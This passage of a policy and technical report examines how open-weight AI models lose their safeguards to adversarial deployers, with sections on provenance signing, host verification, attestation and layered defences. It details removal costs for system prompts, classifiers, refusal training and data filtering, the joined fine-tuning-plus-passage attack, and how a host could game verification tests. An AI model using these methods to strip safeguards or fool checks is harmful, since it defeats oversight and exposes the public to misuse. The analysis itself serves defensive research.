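The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government, argued that a vendor able to withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology can create an operational risk without meaning any harm. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The concern is valid well beyond this case, because a developer that keeps safeguards out of a deployer's reach deliberately keeps this kind of power. The more effective the arrangement, the more reason a powerful customer has to refuse it, and a rival supplier may offer easier terms.

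### Finding altered models and unfaithful hosts

Once the weights are public, a developer can still try to learn where they have gone and what people have done to them.

The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) recommends that model producers publish signed claims about their models, so that users can check who made a file and whether anyone has changed it. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) would extend signing to derived models. Each fine-tuned version would carry a signed link to the version it came from, and platforms and deployers would reject any file without one.

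Signatures help an honest deployer avoid a model that somebody has secretly altered, but they don't stop a deployer from altering the model and running the unsigned file.

Investigators can sometimes trace a model whose maker conceals its origin. In 2025, Sally Zhu and colleagues developed statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently or share a common ancestor, given the weights of both. A watermark puts a faint pattern in a model's output, so that someone can trace a text to the model without seeing the weights. But a deployer with the weights can try to train the watermark away, and investigators cannot test a model that never leaves a private server.

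Library sites such as Hugging Face are well placed to act on what tracing finds, because most people get open models there. They could require uploaders to name the original model and repeat its safety tests, and could remove files that break the rules. Thousands of models there are openly labeled as lacking safeguards, which suggests that enforcement is light so far. If the rules became stricter, the makers of altered models could move to another site.

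#### What Moonshot's verifier checks

Companies that rent out open models are easier to examine, since anyone can send questions to the models they host. Moonshot published a set of tests for checking these hosts, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside its model Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that Moonshot found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts' after users complained of odd benchmark scores.

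The verifier has six parts. The first checks that the host enforces Moonshot's fixed settings, such as the one that controls the randomness of the model's word choices. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, it sends requests with forbidden values and checks that the host rejects them. Two more test whether the model handles images properly. Another uses competition mathematics problems to expose faults that appear only in long answers. The remaining two test whether the model calls outside tools correctly and whether it can complete real programming tasks. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

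The six do not test whether the model refuses harmful requests or whether the host runs a filter. A host could leave out Moonshot's filter and still pass. It might even pass with a model altered to stop refusing, because suppressing refusals can leave general ability almost unchanged.

Adding a safety check would not be difficult. An earlier version of the tool-calling test, described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, replays a fixed set of prompts and compares the host's responses with those from Moonshot's own service. The same method would work for comparing refusal rates on harmful prompts. Moonshot also plans a public leaderboard of hosts. If it had a safety column, small firms could compare the safety of hosts without testing them themselves.

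A dishonest host could recognise the test prompts and answer them with the original model, while serving an altered one to everyone else. Attestation would be harder to cheat, because the hardware would identify the weights behind each answer. But requiring it of every host would be demanding, and ordinary tests can catch the bad settings and engineering mistakes that caused most of the differences Moonshot describes.

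### The case for open weights

Keeping the weights private has serious costs, and not only for people who want to misuse them.

Keeping model weights private makes independent safety research harder. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Outsiders discovered the weaknesses of tamper-resistant training by attacking models whose weights they had. If every developer had kept its weights private, the public would know much less about how fragile refusals are and would have to rely on developers' own reports.

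Open weights also let a hospital or law firm use AI without sending confidential records to another company. A hosted service may promise not to keep prompts, but the customer usually has to trust that promise. The developer can also raise prices, change the model or block a subject without the customer's consent. A deployer with its own copy can keep using a version that works indefinitely.

If only a few companies hold capable models, those companies decide what everyone else may use them for, and a government can influence millions of users by pressuring a handful of firms. In July 2026 Cisco, Dell, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed an open letter arguing that governments should respond to the risks by strengthening the open ecosystem rather than prohibiting it. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* supports the letter and argues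 that open models let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI. Several signatories sell the hardware that open models run on, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion, much as Anthropic does in the opposite one.

Withholding a model's weights may also achieve little if other developers publish theirs. About six months after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it on difficult hacking tests. Keeping Mythos 5's weights private gave defenders those valuable months, but it did not keep the capability from deployers permanently.

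These arguments show that the benefits of openness may sometimes justify losing the safeguards, not that safeguards survive in open models. For a model that adds little to what criminals can already do, those benefits easily outweigh the risk. The case for openness weakens as models become able to help with attacks that could kill many people, because a privacy benefit to many hospitals does not obviously compensate for one such attack.

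Some of the benefits also don't require public weights. Attested hardware could give the hospital its privacy, and a developer could give selected researchers deep access on its own machines. Independence from the developer is much harder to provide this way, because the developer could end either arrangement.

### When the developer is the untrusted deployer

Hosted access protects the public from other deployers by giving the developer control of everything. The developer can rewrite the system prompt, switch off the classifiers, retrain the model for a favoured customer or, for its own purposes, use a version with no safeguards. Grok's behaviour in 2025 showed how quickly a company that runs its own model can change what the public sees.

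Secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders cannot compare the model a developer tested with the one it runs. Attestation could help if it worked in the other direction, with the developer proving something to the public.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to run safety tests on a model without revealing its weights. An enclave publishes proof of the software it is running, and the developer checks this proof before sending in the encrypted model. The enclave signs a hash of the model so that people can match published test results to that exact model.

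A good result is of little use if the developer then serves a different model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes how hardware can identify the model behind an answer. In simplified form, the enclave produces

*proof = Sign(hash of the weights, nonce)*

where the nonce is a fresh number that prevents the developer from reusing an old proof. A further signed record covers the inputs, the system prompt and the output. A customer or regulator could check that a particular answer came from the tested weights and not from a version with a new instruction hidden in its prompt. The enclave only has to hash the weights once, at start-up, and one hardware proof can cover a whole batch of requests, which keeps the cost down.

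Such proof would have exposed an unannounced change to a chatbot's prompt very quickly, but it would not show that the approved prompt was good or that the safety tests measured the right things.

A stronger protection would take the weights out of the developer's sole control. To guard against theft, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners of dangerous models may want to seal the weights from the start of training so that even their own staff cannot read them directly. The developer also could not quietly remove a safeguard if an enclave opened the weights only for software that an outside auditor had also signed. This would be hard to put into practice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that using enclaves for training requires bigger changes to infrastructure and makes models harder to debug. Somebody would also have to choose the auditor, and a government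 that controlled the auditor could abuse that power too.

The public is in the weakest position when the developer and a powerful customer agree. Anthropic told the Department of War that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", the contract would have offered no protection against them. AFPI objects to private companies setting limits on lawful military operations. Anyone who shares that objection has even more reason to want legislatures to set adequate limits, since a law can apply to both the developer and the customer, whichever of them holds the weights.

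Enforcing it would still require evidence. A company that sells a service may provide attestations because its customers ask for them, but a developer or agency that runs a model only for itself has no customers, so an inspector would need a legal right to examine its machines.

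## Whether several safeguards together do better than one

Every safeguard has weaknesses, so the usual advice is to combine several. Tse and colleagues rate data filtering highly but still tell developers not to rely on it alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends combining pretraining, post-training and evaluation techniques for these models.

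Safety engineers call the use of several safeguards together defence in depth, and often picture it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for this approach over searching for a single dependable technique, because no known technique makes AI safe enough by itself.

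The picture assumes that somebody keeps all the slices in place. That is true of an honest deployer but not of an adversarial one.

### When the deployer keeps every layer running

Suppose a hosted model has a filter that misses 5% of attacks and refusal training that misses 10%. If the two fail independently, the share of attacks that get past both is

*0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%*

A third independent layer that misses 20% would bring this down to 0.1%. Several mediocre layers can therefore do better than one good one.

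The calculation is too optimistic if the layers tend to miss the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share that gets past two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

*p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))*

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent. With a correlation of 0.3, the filter and the refusals would together miss about 2.5% of attacks, five times as many as if their misses were independent. If every attack that got past the filter also got past the refusals, the two layers would together miss 5%, and the refusals would add nothing.

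Engineers have known for decades that it is hard to make failures independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

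Language models seem to have the same problem. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested systems that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out, using 560 actions that a checker should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both judges would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but they both missed 5.2%. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% by itself, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Adding the rules to a judge therefore helped more than adding a second judge, even though the rules missed more actions by themselves.

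Nobody was trying to defeat the checks in Yang's test, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and fairly old open model, using attacks that adapted to the defences. One of the safeguards, a guard model, cut the attacks' success rate from 74% to 3% by itself. All seven together brought it to 2%, a further drop too small to mean much.

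They then tested the other six safeguards without the guard model. The best of the six let 65% of attacks succeed. All six together let 57% succeed, more than the 47% predicted from their separate results. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member. The full set of seven also refused 83% of harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones, compared with 8% for the unprotected model.

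*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports more encouraging results for honest deployers. The best single input filter cut successful attacks by 79.9%, three filters together cut them by 94.2%, and four by 95.4%. If the filters had failed independently, three would have left 2.8% of the successful attacks and four 2.2%, about half the 5.8% and 4.6% that actually remained. The loss of usefulness grew from 9.6% with the best single filter to 11.5% with all four.

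Extra layers can therefore help an honest deployer, but usually by less than multiplication predicts, and sometimes hardly at all. *DefenseComposer* (2026) reports on pairs of defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. On average, adding a second defence lowered the attacks' success rate by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points compared with the stronger defence alone.

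### When the deployer removes the layers

In all of these tests, an attack had to get past every layer at once. A deployer with the weights can remove the layers one at a time, check the result after each, and never face that layer again. A classifier that misses 5% of attacks is as easy to leave switched off as one that misses half of them, so the miss rates no longer matter. What matters is the total cost of removal, which is roughly

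*C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ*

where each *c* is the cost of removing one safeguard or getting around it, whichever is cheaper.

The effort of removing several safeguards is the sum of the effort of removing each one, so it grows much more slowly than protection does when the safeguards' effects multiply. In the hosted example, adding refusals to the filter cut successful attacks to a tenth. When the deployer can remove the safeguards, adding a second one that is no harder to remove than the first can at most double the total effort.

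Take the company that downloaded a model with all four safeguards. The amounts below are invented, but their ranking follows the evidence so far.

| Safeguard | What the company does | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Deletes it | $50 |
| Classifier | Leaves it switched off | $50 |
| Refusal training | Trains it away | $1,000 |
| Data filtering | Collects documents and teaches the subject | $20,000 |
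| Total | | $21,100 |

Filtering accounts for about 95% of the total cost of defeating the safeguards. Doubling the cost of removing the refusals would raise the total by less than 5%, and ten more classifiers would add $500. But doubling the cost of teaching the model the subject that was filtered out would nearly double the total. On a hosted service with independent layers, by contrast, halving the miss rate of any layer would halve the number of successful attacks.

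Which layer is hardest also depends on what the company wants. If it only needs facts that a search tool can find, it doesn't have to teach the model anything. Suppose connecting the tool costs $500. The total then falls to $1,600, and the refusals become the most expensive layer.

Even in a hosted system, an attacker can sometimes defeat the layers one at a time. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a set of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence. A host can make this harder by not revealing which layer blocked a request, and can close the accounts of people who keep trying. Neither measure works against a deployer that runs all the layers on its own machines.

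### Filtering and circuit breaking together

Deep Ignorance provides the most direct evidence on combining safeguards inside the weights. O'Brien and colleagues took models trained on filtered data and added circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations behind harmful answers. They also tried a version with latent adversarial training.

Filtering and circuit breaking each made up for some of the other's weaknesses. Filtering alone did worse than circuit breaking against prompts that began with 16 example test questions with answers, but the combination resisted these prompts well. The combination also resisted attacks on the model's activations better than filtering alone, with about the same general ability. It was at best slightly better than filtering alone against fine-tuning.

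Adding circuit breaking to filtering helped most clearly when the researchers supplied the missing knowledge in the prompt. Filtering alone had failed this test, but with circuit breaking added, the model resisted answering correctly even though the prompt contained the answer. Filtering controls only what the model learns in training, whereas circuit breaking disrupts how the model processes the subject, wherever the text comes from.

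This gain has a drawback for a developer that hosts its own model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model can still use text it is given, so such a developer could give trusted customers access to a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else. Circuit breaking would interfere with that arrangement.

#### The joined attack

None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage, probably because fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking and the passage then provided what the filter had removed. Each safeguard had stopped an attack that the other could not, but a deployer could use both attacks on the same model.

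Circuit breaking probably added little to the cost, because fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text had been enough to undo it in the unfiltered model.

The result shows that two safeguards with different strengths can still fail together against a deployer who attacks them one at a time. It doesn't show that the altered models would help much with research, because the researchers had a language model write the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them with the passage in view.

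#### An added layer that backfired

O'Brien and colleagues also hoped that false documents would strengthen filtering, but the documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject. One of the two sets contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. For the other, a language model radically rewrote the papers and added many references to high-school cell biology.

The researchers suspect that rewriting each paper separately failed to give the model a coherent set of false beliefs. They also trained small chat models on answers that complied incompetently with harmful requests, but this did not protect the models against jailbreaks either.

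Fool's Gold later had more success by training models to give false answers only once their refusals were gone. Adding falsehoods may therefore be a sound idea even though the earlier version failed. But a developer can't assume that an extra layer is harmless, and has to test the combination it plans to release.

### Other combinations

Experiments in 2026 suggest that the benefit of a second safeguard depends heavily on when the developer adds it. Glarou and Jaggi made their largest filtered model about 20 times as hard to retrain by adding suppression during pretraining, but only about 1.5 times as hard by adding unlearning afterwards. Most of the effect of unlearning disappeared early in fine-tuning. Suppression worked on the model while it was still learning, so there was no separate layer for fine-tuning to remove.

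Suppression alone also made the smallest model harder to retrain, but combining it with filtering gave a better balance between resistance to retraining and general ability. This is good evidence for using both, although fine-tuning still overcame every method tested.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues applied their method for slowing down training to a model that had already undergone unlearning. Without it, the unlearned model passed 60% on WMDP-Bio after 20 to 120 steps of fine-tuning. The added layer stopped ordinary fine-tuning, but when the researchers enlarged the model enough to cancel it, the score recovered within a few steps. The layer made more work for the attacker, but the unlearning underneath was still easy to undo.

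Adding more protection to refusals has also brought only limited gains. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) added a further safeguard to models with hardened refusals. This reduced the success of simple attacks by 10–20%, but a substantial gap remained. A more basic limit, according to Russinovich, is that hardening a refusal does not restrict what a deployer can get from the model once the refusal is gone. Two layers that both protect the refusal therefore leave the same knowledge exposed when they fail.

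### What the argument for combining requires

Defence in depth can stop an adversarial deployer only if the layers fail for different reasons, removing one does not make the next easier to remove, and removing them all takes more resources than the deployer will spend.

Some evidence suggests that layers can fail for different reasons. Filtering and circuit breaking each stopped attacks that the other missed, and Yang's fixed rules caught actions that the judges missed. Adding more layers of the same kind is less promising.

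But different mechanisms can still share a weakness. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, warns that a common cause can disable several barriers that look separate. For an open-weight model, the common cause is the download, which gives the deployer access to all four safeguards at once.

According to the same work, independence also requires that one barrier's failure not make another's much more likely. The evidence is mixed. Filtering holds up fairly well, since harmless fine-tuning that destroyed circuit breaking did not bring back the filtered knowledge. A start-up that lost circuit breaking by accident would therefore keep the protection from filtering.

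When a deployer deliberately teaches the model a subject missing from its training data, the same training run may also weaken the model's refusals and any circuit breaking, so the deployer could remove several safeguards at once. Leaving out the classifier also lets the deployer see everything the altered model writes, which makes it easier to check whether the next removal has worked. In such cases, removing the safeguards together takes less effort than the total for removing each one separately. None of the experiments above measured the effort needed to remove a classifier, refusals and filtering from the same model, so the size of the saving is unknown.

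The requirement that removing the safeguards cost more than the deployer will pay has the least support. Retraining the Deep Ignorance models cost less than $200 in computing, and removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 cost a few thousand dollars. Good training documents may cost much more, but even the hypothetical total of $21,100 would not stop a company that expected to profit from the altered model. It might well stop a curious individual, at least until somebody else published an altered copy.

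It is also uncertain how hard the strongest layer is to remove. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues found that a low-effort change, which left the filtered Deep Ignorance model's answers the same, removed most of its advantage over the unfiltered model in a short relearning test. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues retrained the same filtered model to above 60% on WMDP-Bio in about 126 steps at their highest learning rate, although 510 steps were not enough at a lower one. These attacks differed from those in the original study, so the results don't refute its findings, but they make it risky to base a defence on the 10,000-step figure.

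A developer with a limited budget should therefore strengthen the layer that is hardest to remove, or add one that takes a different and difficult kind of work to remove. Sealed hardware might be such a layer. While the enclave holds, the deployer has to get past the classifier, the refusals and the filtering together, as a user of a hosted service would, so improving any of them still helps. A deployer who breaks the enclave and extracts the weights can again remove the other layers one at a time.
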